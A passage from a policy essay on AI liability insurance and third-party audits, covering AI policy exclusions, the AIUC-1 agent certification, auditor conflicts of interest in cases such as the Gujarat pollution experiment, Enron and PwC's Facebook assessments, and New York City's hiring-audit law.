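If the company makes a claim, the insurer investigates whether the policy covers the loss and whether the company told the truth in its application. This can be the most thorough check. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had said it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Travelers found that the manufacturer used it only for its firewall, and the two companies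 agreed to cancel the policy. The investigation only saved Travelers money, whereas a check before the sale could have prompted the manufacturer to fix the problem.

### What a safer product is worth to an insurer

An insurer's expected loss is the probability of a claim multiplied by the amount it would have to pay:

expected loss = probability × insured loss

If the refund agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million claim, the expected loss is 0.02 × $10 million = $200,000 a year. The premium has to be higher than this, because it also pays for staff, profit and a margin for error.

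Suppose the company can halve the chance of a claim by limiting what the agent may do. The expected loss falls to $100,000, so the insurer can afford a discount of up to $100,000 a year. If these limits cost the company $60,000 a year, the discount could cover them, provided the insurer believes they work and passes on at least $60,000 of the saving.

The incentive is much weaker when most of the harm falls outside the policy. If the accident would do $1 billion of damage, an insurer whose policy pays at most $10 million covers only 1% of it. Cutting the yearly chance of the accident from 2% to 1% would prevent an average of $10 million of harm a year but save the insurer only $100,000. A fix that cost $1 million a year would therefore prevent far more harm than it cost, but an insurance discount would probably cover no more than a tenth of its price. The company might pay for the fix anyway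 if it feared having to cover the other $990 million itself. It has less reason to do so if the courts would not hold it liable, or if it would go bankrupt long before paying the full amount.

Expected claims also limit how closely an insurer can examine a customer. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate, even an AAL-1 audit of a frontier developer would cost more than the $200,000 that this insurer expects to pay in claims. Testing a refund agent should cost much less, but insurers will often have to rely on questionnaires or on audits that the applicant has paid for.

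### Policies that exclude AI

For years most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so insurers paid for AI-related losses under ordinary liability or cyber policies. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) calls this arrangement "silent AI" and reports that it is ending. In January 2026 Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

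*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three AI exclusions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third applies to injury and damage caused by a company's products or finished work. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions. It may not become clear how many insurers will use them until customers renew their policies.

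Insurers have good reason to be wary, because AI failures can happen all at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line that passes an entire run of defective goods. The risk is greater when many companies rely on the same model. Suppose an insurer sells 100 policies like the one for the refund agent. If the agents fail independently, the insurer can expect about two claims a year, or $20 million. If all 100 run on one model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about once every 50 years. The average annual payout is the same, but in the second case a single failure of the model could bankrupt the insurer.

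The wording will probably cause disputes. The broadest exclusion applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a system trained on data that can create content or responses. Suppose a chatbot draws up a warehouse's shift schedule and an exhausted worker then injures a visitor with a forklift. The insurer might say the injury arose out of the chatbot's schedule, while the warehouse would blame the driver. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, so it has an interest in keeping cover available, but the forklift example seems to support his warning.

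Many insurance policies still don't mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a report which found that most insurers were silent on the subject and that this could lead to disputed claims. Some British insurers are now explicitly writing AI cover into their policies, while American insurers are concentrating on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

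Exclusions also affect audits, because an insurer has a reason to examine an AI system only if it knowingly accepts the risk. An insurer that excludes AI losses no longer needs to ask about AI, and one that covers them without realising it has no reason to ask.

### AI insurance on sale

A few insurers do cover the performance of AI systems. The German reinsurer Munich Re has done so since 2018. Its specialists examine a model and agree on a level of performance, and Munich Re pays if the model falls short. For example, a company could promise customers that its fraud-detection software will catch 95% of fraudulent payments, and Munich Re would cover the cost if the software caught fewer.

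Armilla, a Canadian company that began by testing AI models, launched a similar product in 2025 with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers share risks. The Financial Times reported that the policy could pay if, for instance, a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Such cover depends on testing, because nobody can show that performance has fallen without measuring it at the start.

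Other insurers have added AI cover to existing products. The London insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September 2026, after its competitor Beazley made a similar move (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*).

AIUC, which launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, sells insurance for AI agents. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that promotes start-ups to job seekers, reports that the price depends on an audit and that policies cover up to $50 million. That limit would be ample for most agents that handle refunds but small compared with the damage a frontier model might do. AIUC has since raised $40 million, according to *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026).

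The insurers do not appear to have published how many claims they have paid or what they charge, so outsiders can't check whether companies that did well in tests later have fewer losses. Dattani says that insurers themselves see little of the relevant data. He says small companies lose thousands or tens of thousands of dollars to AI failures and often write the money off.

### The AIUC-1 standard

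AIUC bases its insurance on its own standard, AIUC-1. According to *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026), the standard has 51 requirements, including some on password and key security, human oversight, and running code in an isolated environment. AIUC-1 certifies a particular agent, unlike ISO/IEC 42001, which certifies how an organisation manages AI.

AIUC tests the agent with thousands of simulated attacks and issues the certificate, while an audit firm collects evidence about the company's procedures and writes a report. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, was the first to do these audits. BSI, Britain's national standards body, offers the same service through its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The Cloud Security Alliance says the whole process takes four to eight weeks.

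An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, and outside testers must examine the agent at least every three months. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists dangerous advice, bias and deception among the things they test for. The tests are much more frequent than the yearly checks for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but a company could still run a new, untested model for almost three months between them.

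It's also unclear what happens when an agent fails a retest. Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI and so benefits when companies worry about this, found no published procedure for repairing the fault or withdrawing the certificate (*AIUC-1 Explained*, 2026). Buyers still need to know whether a certified agent passed its latest test. The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser advises them to ask for the results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit (*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*).

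Zeltser also found that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". The company seeking a certificate decides which of its agents to submit, and with which tools and data. A company could certify an agent that only answers questions and then advertise the certificate to customers whose version can also issue refunds. He adds that documents alone may be enough to meet some of the requirements on safety and harm to society.

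Companies that have certified an agent include the voice-software maker ElevenLabs, the coding platform Lovable and the accounting firm KPMG. KPMG had a tool that interviews its staff certified under AIUC-1. A KPMG representative told CFO Dive that the certificate was "evidence of rigor" but did not eliminate risk.

In October 2026 AIUC announced a joint offering with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 report on the company's security controls. The offering is still in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027, according to the AICPA's own magazine, the Journal of Accountancy.

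The accountants would be bound by professional rules on independence, which AIUC-1 has so far lacked. But if AIUC keeps running the attack tests itself, those rules won't apply to the people who produce the most important evidence.

### Writing the standard, running the tests and selling the cover

Zeltser compares AIUC-1 to the credit rating system before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies gave inflated ratings to risky investments partly because the companies selling them paid for the ratings. AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, approves the auditors, tests the AI agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies that pass. It may therefore lose a potential insurance customer each time it refuses a certificate.

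AIUC's founders reply that insurance changes the incentive, because an insurer has to pay when a certified agent fails, whereas a rating agency lost nothing directly when an investment it had praised became worthless. They also argue that an insurer has reason to choose sensible requirements, since it will pay too many claims if the requirements are too lax and nobody will buy its policies if they are too strict.

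The strength of this reply depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard, citing media reports, says that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs and prices the policies for a partner, which bears the losses, and it earns a commission that may rise when claims are low.

| Task | Who does it | What they lose if a certified agent causes a large claim |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard and approving auditors | AIUC | Reputation |
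| Testing the agent and issuing the certificate | AIUC | Reputation and perhaps future fees |
| Collecting evidence on procedures | An audit firm that the company chooses | Reputation |
| Pricing and selling the policy | AIUC, for a partner | Some commission, and possibly the partnership |
| Paying the claim | The partner insurer | The insured loss |

Suppose, using invented figures, that AIUC earned 15% of a $300,000 premium, plus another 5% in a year with few claims. A $10 million claim would cost AIUC its $15,000 bonus and cost the partner $10 million. AIUC would lose more if the agents it tested kept failing, because the partner could stop working with it and leave it with no policies to sell. So AIUC has a stake in the results, but its losses would be much smaller and come later than "the insurer pays" suggests. A partner could protect itself by hiring its own testers to repeat some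 of AIUC's work.

AIUC also helps companies pass. The Cloud Security Alliance says AIUC's own team finds gaps in a client's controls and works with the client to close them. This probably makes the agents safer. But Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, argues in Desai (2026), *Schellman CEO*, that the objectivity of an evaluator that helped design the controls under review "deserves scrutiny". Desai was writing about the White House accord with AI developers and praised the AICPA offering as a promising step. The same concern may apply to AIUC, whose standard Schellman is paid to audit against.

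The audited companies also have some influence over the standard. After getting its tool certified, KPMG announced that it would join the group of more than 250 security leaders who help shape AIUC-1 (KPMG). Standards bodies normally consult the companies they affect, because those companies know what is practical. But it may be hard to add a requirement that most members would fail.

Kvist has argued for outside testers by saying, "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies" (Fortune, 2025). The comparison works against AIUC in one respect, because the best-known American crash tester, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is funded by many car insurers and sells no policies. It therefore has no reason to go easy on a car to win a customer.

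### Can insurers do a regulator's job?

The idea that insurers can make people safer is old. Kvist cites Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which set rules for building houses and sent inspectors to check. Around 1900, when faulty wiring was burning down houses, American insurers paid for Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical products.

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue drew on such cases in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) to argue that insurers can regulate behaviour, sometimes better than governments. An insurer can charge careless customers more, require precautions, send inspectors, teach customers how to avoid accidents and refuse claims from those who broke the rules. It also has data from thousands of policies and loses money if it misjudges a risk, while an official who writes a bad safety rule usually doesn't.

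Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that this view greatly overstates what insurers do. They say insurers spread the cost of accidents very well but usually have only a modest effect on how many happen. An insurer cares about the losses its policies cover, and it can often protect itself more cheaply by raising the premium, lowering the coverage limit or excluding the risk than by changing a customer's conduct. Safety research is also expensive, and competitors can copy the results for free.

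The exclusions of 2026 fit Abraham and Schwarcz's account better. Many American insurers first responded to a new risk they could not price by moving to stop covering it. Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument fits the smaller group that chose to test AI systems and insure them. Franklin's company also had an advantage that AI insurers lack, because a burnt house is easy to see and its owner will make a claim.

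If the résumé-scoring program unfairly rejects 10,000 women, most will never know why. If five of them sue and settle for $50,000 each, the insurer loses $250,000. Even a perfectly priced premium would reflect that loss rather than the harm to all 10,000 women. Underwriting audits are therefore likely to focus more on false refunds than on discrimination, because the victim of a false refund is a business that notices the missing money.

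The law matters for the same reason, since liability insurance generally pays only when the policyholder is legally responsible for the harm. Stan argues that insurance for AI agents avoids the uncertainty over who is to blame by making someone responsible by contract. This works only if the policy pays for the loss without proof of fault.

The host of The Cognitive Revolution concedes that the insurance market may be unable to cover the largest risks from AI, which would leave the government as insurer of last resort. He expects the government to benefit anyway from the standards and audits that insurers create. This is plausible for precautions that prevent both small and large accidents, such as good control over what an agent may do, but less so for precautions that only prevent catastrophes no policy covers.

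### What happened with cyber insurance

Insurance against hacking and data breaches is the closest test of these arguments. It too began with policies that did not address the risk. Years of lawsuits and exclusions followed, and then insurers sold separate products. Many people hoped insurers would push customers to improve their security.

For a long time, cyber insurers put only mild pressure on companies to improve their security. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019), by Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, examined documents that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Some insurers charged a flat rate, and others based the price on factors such as a company's revenue and industry. Only the more sophisticated ones adjusted it for the company's security practices, so a careful company insured by one of the others would have earned no discount for its care. *Cyber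 Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (2021), from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, concluded that the industry had not lived up to the hope that it would improve security.

As ransomware spread, claims on separate cyber policies in the United States reached 73% of premiums in 2020, up from an average of 42% over the previous five years, according to the rating agency Fitch. In response, insurers raised their prices and began to require precautions such as multi-factor authentication and secure backups. Many companies adopted these to keep their cover, which supports Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument. But the insurers acted only after attacks had become common, and the Travelers case shows that a company could say it had taken a precaution when it had not.

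Insurers have also had trouble learning from their losses. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found that lawyers often take charge after a breach and discourage investigators from writing a full report, because the other side in a lawsuit might obtain it. The insurer may then pay for a breach without finding out which precaution would have prevented it. Lawyers for O'Neil's clients have given them similar advice about AI audits, so AI insurers may run into the same problem.

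The lessons of cyber insurance may not carry over in detail either. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risks, says that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). She has a product to sell, and the figure depends on what counts as an AI incident. But multi-factor authentication wouldn't stop a customer from talking the refund agent into a false refund. An insurer that used its cyber questionnaire for AI agents could get honest answers from every applicant and still not know which agents were safe.

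## How payment by the audited company affects findings

An insurer that tests an AI agent spends its own money to protect itself, but most outside auditors are paid by the company they examine. This auditee-pays model is common in many fields besides AI, so most of the evidence about its effects comes from older fields such as accounting and pollution control.

### How a company can influence its auditor

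A company that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one. It can find out which firms tend to give favourable reports, so it doesn't have to ask for one. Auditors know this, which gives a firm that wants more work a reason to become known for leniency.

How the hope of being hired again affects auditors depends on who chooses them. In an idealised scheme based on earlier research, Stein and colleagues describe auditors chosen by the audited company as lenient and those appointed by a public body as careful, in both cases because they want to be chosen again.

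An audit firm may also sell the company other services. Suppose a firm charges $200,000 to audit the résumé-scoring program and hopes to win a $2 million contract to help retailers install it. An unfavorable report could lose the firm a contract worth ten times the audit fee.

Individual auditors may want a job at the company they audit, which can often pay more than an audit firm. An auditor who plans to apply there has a personal reason to avoid a quarrel, even if the audit firm has nothing to lose from one.

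Control of the scope can produce a favourable report even from an honest auditor, as in ORCAA's limited audit of HireVue.

Even evaluators that don't charge developers, such as METR, depend on their goodwill for access to future models, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this may pressure evaluators to avoid critical findings.

### When softening a report pays

Suppose an auditor has found a serious fault and can either report it plainly or play it down. Financially, the auditor gains by softening the report when

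a × V > q × L

Here *a* is the added chance of losing the client after a bad report, and *V* is the value of future business with that client. *q* is the chance that someone exposes the softened report, and *L* is what the auditor would lose from exposure.

In an invented example, a bad report makes the auditor 40 percentage points more likely to lose a client worth $5 million in future business. Reporting honestly then costs the auditor an average of 0.4 × $5 million = $2 million. If a softened report has a 2% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost $50 million in lawsuits and lost clients, softening costs an average of 0.02 × $50 million = $1 million. The auditor is therefore $1 million better off, on average, softening the report.

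If the chance of exposure rises to 5%, the expected cost of softening is $2.5 million and honesty pays. The break-even point is 4%.

A company can raise V by offering the auditor consulting work. It can lower q with a confidentiality agreement, which prevents outsiders from comparing the report with the evidence. It can also bring q close to zero by narrowing the audit's scope, because a report that omits a fault outside its scope contains nothing false to expose.

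The model leaves out professional pride, which keeps many auditors honest even when dishonesty would pay. It also treats an audit firm as one person, but the partner in charge of a client may get much of the benefit of keeping it, through pay and promotion, while colleagues bear most of the loss from a scandal. And nobody knows q for AI audits, because a successfully softened report looks like any other. The model can't predict how many AI auditors soften their reports, but it helps explain what happened when researchers changed the incentives of real auditors.

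### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat is an industrial state in western India with severe air and water pollution. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme has required certain highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the state's pollution control board.

The scheme's rules included strong safeguards. For example, an audit firm could serve the same plant for only three years in a row and could lose its certification for false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

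Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the board. It covered all 473 plants in two regions that were subject to audits by private firms. The researchers randomly placed 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
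- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, so the plant paid nothing.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these repeat measurements backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the backchecks. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

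Near the end of the second year, engineers also backchecked a sample of plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors in advance. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, but the backchecks found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

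Auditors under the old rules also reported a suspicious number of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. A reading in that range lets a plant pass without looking unusually clean.

| Rules | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Backchecks just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80% across all pollutants. The gap between 39% and 14% suggests that some false reports remained.

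Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come just from better auditors joining the scheme. In Gujarat, at least, much of the bias went away when the incentives changed, although the psychologist Max Bazerman and colleagues, whom Duflo and colleagues cite, argue that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

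Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

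The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. These plants were the most likely to be punished if an auditor reported honestly. The board threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit. It did so in under 10% of cases where readings were less than 1.5 times the limit.

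The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because it introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment, backchecks and a fee nearly twice the usual price all at once. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began a year later, which suggests that the bonuses helped. But they began at the same time for every plant under the new rules, so something else could have caused the jump.

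Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the reform depended on each other. Without backchecks, an auditor could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing readings, and a reputation for leniency would still have brought in work if auditors hadn't been assigned at random. So the experiment doesn't show that paying AI auditors from a central fund would be enough to make them honest.

Some AI audits would be easy to backcheck. For example, a second team could rerun a bias test on the same version of a hiring tool and compare the results. An auditor's opinion that a developer's board oversees risk adequately would be much harder to backcheck, since two honest auditors might disagree. The pollution board could also shut a plant down. If nobody with such power reads an AI audit, a more truthful report may not change what the company does.

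### Credit ratings and factory inspections

A credit-rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers appeared to have more business at stake. A difference in the agencies' methods would not by itself explain that pattern.

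In 2011, Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are complex investments built from many loans. The team that monitored existing ratings judged these investments more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued ratings. When the teams disagreed, the size of the gap helped predict later downgrades. The agency therefore seems to have known enough to give better ratings than the ones it sold.

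Clothing brands and other large buyers often require inspections of their suppliers' factories, and either the buyer or the supplier may pay. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 inspections at almost 6,000 suppliers, all by one large auditing company. Inspectors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid, and also when someone on the team had inspected the factory before.

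Nobody assigned the payer at random, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. Suppliers that pay for their own inspections may run better factories, for instance. The finding about returning inspectors has a plausible explanation other than money. People tend to look where they looked last time and may come to see problems as the managers do. Critics of embedded AI evaluators fear the same effect.

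Short and colleagues also found that less experienced or less trained teams reported fewer violations. Changing who pays for audits would not fix gaps in inspectors' experience or training.

In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan weeks after auditors had certified its working conditions. Locked exits and barred windows, which the standard forbade, trapped some of them. The certificate was clearly wrong, but we can't infer from that alone whether the auditors were compromised, careless or deceived.

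### Enron and Arthur Andersen

The same uncertainty applies to the most famous failure in financial auditing. Enron, a Houston energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after using partnerships to hide debts and inflate its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved its accounts for years. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services.

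There is good evidence that Andersen had these fees in mind. In February 2001, its senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to do so. According to an internal email about the meeting, they discussed the risks in Enron's accounting and the possibility that its fees would reach $100 million a year. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Soon after the meeting, following complaints from Enron, Andersen removed him from his role in reviewing the company's accounts.

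Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, gave a different explanation, telling Congress that Enron had withheld crucial information about one of the partnerships. Others blamed American accounting rules, which let a company leave a partnership's debts off its books if outsiders put up as little as 3% of the capital. An inquiry for Enron's board, led by the law dean William Powers, found plenty of wrongdoing by Enron's managers but also concluded that Andersen had failed in its professional duties.

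Andersen risked its existence for Enron, a client that brought in less than 1% of its worldwide revenue. One reason may be that David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, had built his career on Enron, and losing the client would have hurt him far more than it would have hurt the firm.

These explanations are compatible, because an auditor eager to keep a client may ask fewer questions and so be easier to deceive. We can't observe how Andersen would have audited Enron without the consulting fees, so the case is weaker evidence about payment than the experiment in Gujarat. Even so, Congress took the conflict of interest seriously enough that in 2002 it restricted the other services auditors may sell to companies they audit.

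Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. It stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people.

### PwC's assessments of Facebook

The FTC accused Facebook in 2011 of misleading users about their privacy. To settle the case, Facebook agreed to have its privacy programme assessed every two years for 20 years. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) required a "qualified, objective, independent third-party professional" to do the assessments. Facebook chose the assessor, subject to the FTC's approval, and hired the accounting firm PwC. Facebook had to send the FTC the first assessment, but later ones only if the agency asked for them.

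Facebook also had a lot of influence over the criteria. In a letter accompanying the first assessment, Facebook (2013) described the report as documenting "our assertions and controls". Controls are specific safeguards, such as privacy training for new employees. PwC tested whether the controls worked, but a company that writes its own controls can leave out the difficult ones.

PwC did find one problem in 2013. It found little evidence that Facebook checked how phone makers handled the user data they were given access to. According to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019), Facebook responded by changing the control so that phone makers only had to agree to its data policy. PwC found no exceptions when it tested the new control in the next two assessments.

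The auditor had found a real fault, and Facebook had removed the finding by rewriting the test. The public learned of this only in 2018, when Senator Ron Wyden shared a letter from Facebook with The New York Times, according to Engadget's *Facebook didn't check how phone makers handled the user data it shared* (2018).

The scope of PwC's work also had gaps. In 2015, the FTC asked how far PwC had examined the companies that Facebook had recently bought. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook forwarded it to the FTC. According to the letters, published with the reply from Facebook (2015), PwC had left out businesses that still operated independently, except where they used Facebook's own controls. PwC argued that the FTC's order covered only Facebook's own programme.

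PwC's 2017 assessment of Facebook covered the previous two years and again found that the controls were working well enough to protect users' privacy. By then the political consulting company Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of 87 million users, according to the privacy group EPIC (2018).

The scandal became public in March 2018, and the FTC reopened its investigation. In June 2019, PwC gave Facebook a very different report, saying that it had been unable to complete the assessment but would otherwise have concluded that the controls were not effective enough (The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*). The following month, Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion fine.

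PwC's changed conclusion fits the incentive model, because another clean report in 2019 would almost certainly have embarrassed the firm. But the scandal had revealed faults that PwC may not have known about, so an honest auditor would have changed its conclusion too.

Weak criteria may explain much of PwC's earlier leniency. The professional standards PwC used required only a "reasonable basis" for a conclusion, and MLex reports that in practice a written policy often counted as evidence. In 2012, PwC also gave a clean report to Google, which was under a similar order. The FTC soon took action against Google for bypassing privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser, after The Wall Street Journal exposed the practice. David Vladeck, an FTC official who had promoted the orders, later told MLex that "we probably would write them differently".

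Still, weak criteria and the company's influence are hard to separate. The privacy association IAPP quotes The New York Times as reporting that Facebook "largely dictates the scope of each assessment".

Later events at Facebook suggest that stricter criteria can help even when the company still picks its assessor. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) required assessors to identify weaknesses and not rely mainly on management's word. Facebook hired a different firm, Protiviti, which reported "gaps and weaknesses" in July 2021, according to Insurance Journal (2023). The FTC cited these findings when it accused the company, by then called Meta, of breaking the new order. Protiviti thus criticised the client that hired it, though it may have been stricter because of the new rules, the recent scandal or its own standards.

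### Can reputation and liability keep auditors honest?

Supporters of letting the audited company pay argue that an auditor's reputation is its main asset. Companies pay for audits so that other people will believe their claims, and nobody believes an auditor known for false reports. People harmed by a false report may also sue the auditor. On this view, an auditor would lose more from a false report than it would gain by keeping any one client.

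Duflo and colleagues mention evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. But most plants only needed a report to file with the board, and a cheap, lenient one was enough. Reputation gives auditors more reason to be accurate when the report's reader can punish a company for hiring a bad auditor, as a bank can by refusing a loan.

The argument is weaker when an auditor has few clients. Suppose each client is worth the same amount, V, and exposure would cost the auditor all its other clients but lead to no lawsuits. With *n* clients, the loss is (n − 1) × V. Honesty pays when q × (n − 1) × V is greater than a × V. The value of a client cancels out, which leaves

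q × (n − 1) > a

With the earlier figures of a = 0.4 and q = 0.02, the auditor needs at least 21 other clients for honesty to be more profitable than dishonesty. An auditor with only five clients has four others to lose, so the chance of exposure would have to be above 10%. Paying the auditor more per audit would not help, because it raises the expected losses from honesty and dishonesty in the same proportion.

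Only a few companies train the most capable models, so an auditor that specialises in them can't have many clients. If those companies talk to each other, a critical report on one could lose the auditor several clients, and concern for its reputation among them would push it towards leniency. An auditor that also works for banks and hospitals has more to lose from a scandal, but Arthur Andersen had thousands of clients and still failed.

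Frontier developers have few auditors to choose from. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. They put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20. A developer that drops one evaluator may struggle to find another, which should make evaluators more willing to report unfavourable findings. But this helps only if the developer has to be evaluated, since otherwise it can drop the evaluator without replacing it.

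Training more auditors would ease the shortage, but it would also make it easier for companies to shop for a lenient one. Short and colleagues cite research finding that private auditors were laxer when they faced more competition. Limited competition does not guarantee quality either, since a few large agencies dominated credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

Lawsuits also deter an auditor only up to the amount it can pay. If a small firm has $10 million in assets and insurance, a $50 million judgment can cost it only $10 million. At a 2% chance of exposure, the expected loss is $200,000, far less than the $2 million the firm would gain by softening the report in the earlier example. Rejected job applicants also cannot sue over a bias they never discover.

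Independent checks could make up for an auditor's small number of clients. If someone repeated one in five audits, as the engineers did with measurements in Gujarat, and always recognised a softened report, the chance of exposure would be at least 20%. That is twice the chance needed to make honesty more profitable for the auditor with five clients.

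## Audits that a law orders and private firms perform

A company can avoid a bad result from a voluntary audit by refusing to have one. A legally required audit removes that choice, but the company usually still picks and pays the private firm that does the work. New York City and the European Union have both required such audits long enough to have a track record, and Illinois has since ordered audits of frontier AI developers.

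### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in 2023. It covers employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. These employers must get a yearly bias audit, post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the tool's maker or have a financial interest in either. The audit fee does not count as a financial interest.

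The main result of the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

When the retailer in the earlier example raised its cutoff to 80, it interviewed 40 of 400 women (10%) and 120 of 600 men (20%). The impact ratio for women was 0.10 ÷ 0.20 = 0.50. Auditors calculate ratios for men and women, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women. They don't have to cover age or disability.

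Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The retailer could publish its ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool. It might hesitate to publish, though, because a rejected applicant could cite the figure in a discrimination lawsuit.

Many tools score each applicant and leave the selection to the employer. For these tools, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score of all applicants. This can hide a large gap in who advances. If 190 of the 400 women (47.5%) and 310 of the 600 men (51.7%) score above the median, the published ratio is 0.92. But if the retailer interviews only the highest scorers, women may advance at half the rate of men.

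*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules leave other decisions to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool and what evidence to collect. An audit can also omit some historical data, such as data from particular periods, if the summary discloses the omission. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list the reliability of the data among the law's problems. Their company makes software for these audits.

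*Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of Barcelona's public employment agency, illustrates what a single overall comparison can miss. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered with the agency and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be chance. When the researchers examined each stage and type of job separately, they found five disparities. In shortlisting for mid-salary jobs, for example, the impact ratio was 0.786. They argue that an audit of the kind New York requires would have cleared the agency. New York's audits examine a tool's selections rather than final hires, so the comparison isn't exact, but an overall average can hide disparities in both.

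### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had students check 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. The students found audits from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. According to *Applied and Filtered*, 96% of the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.80.

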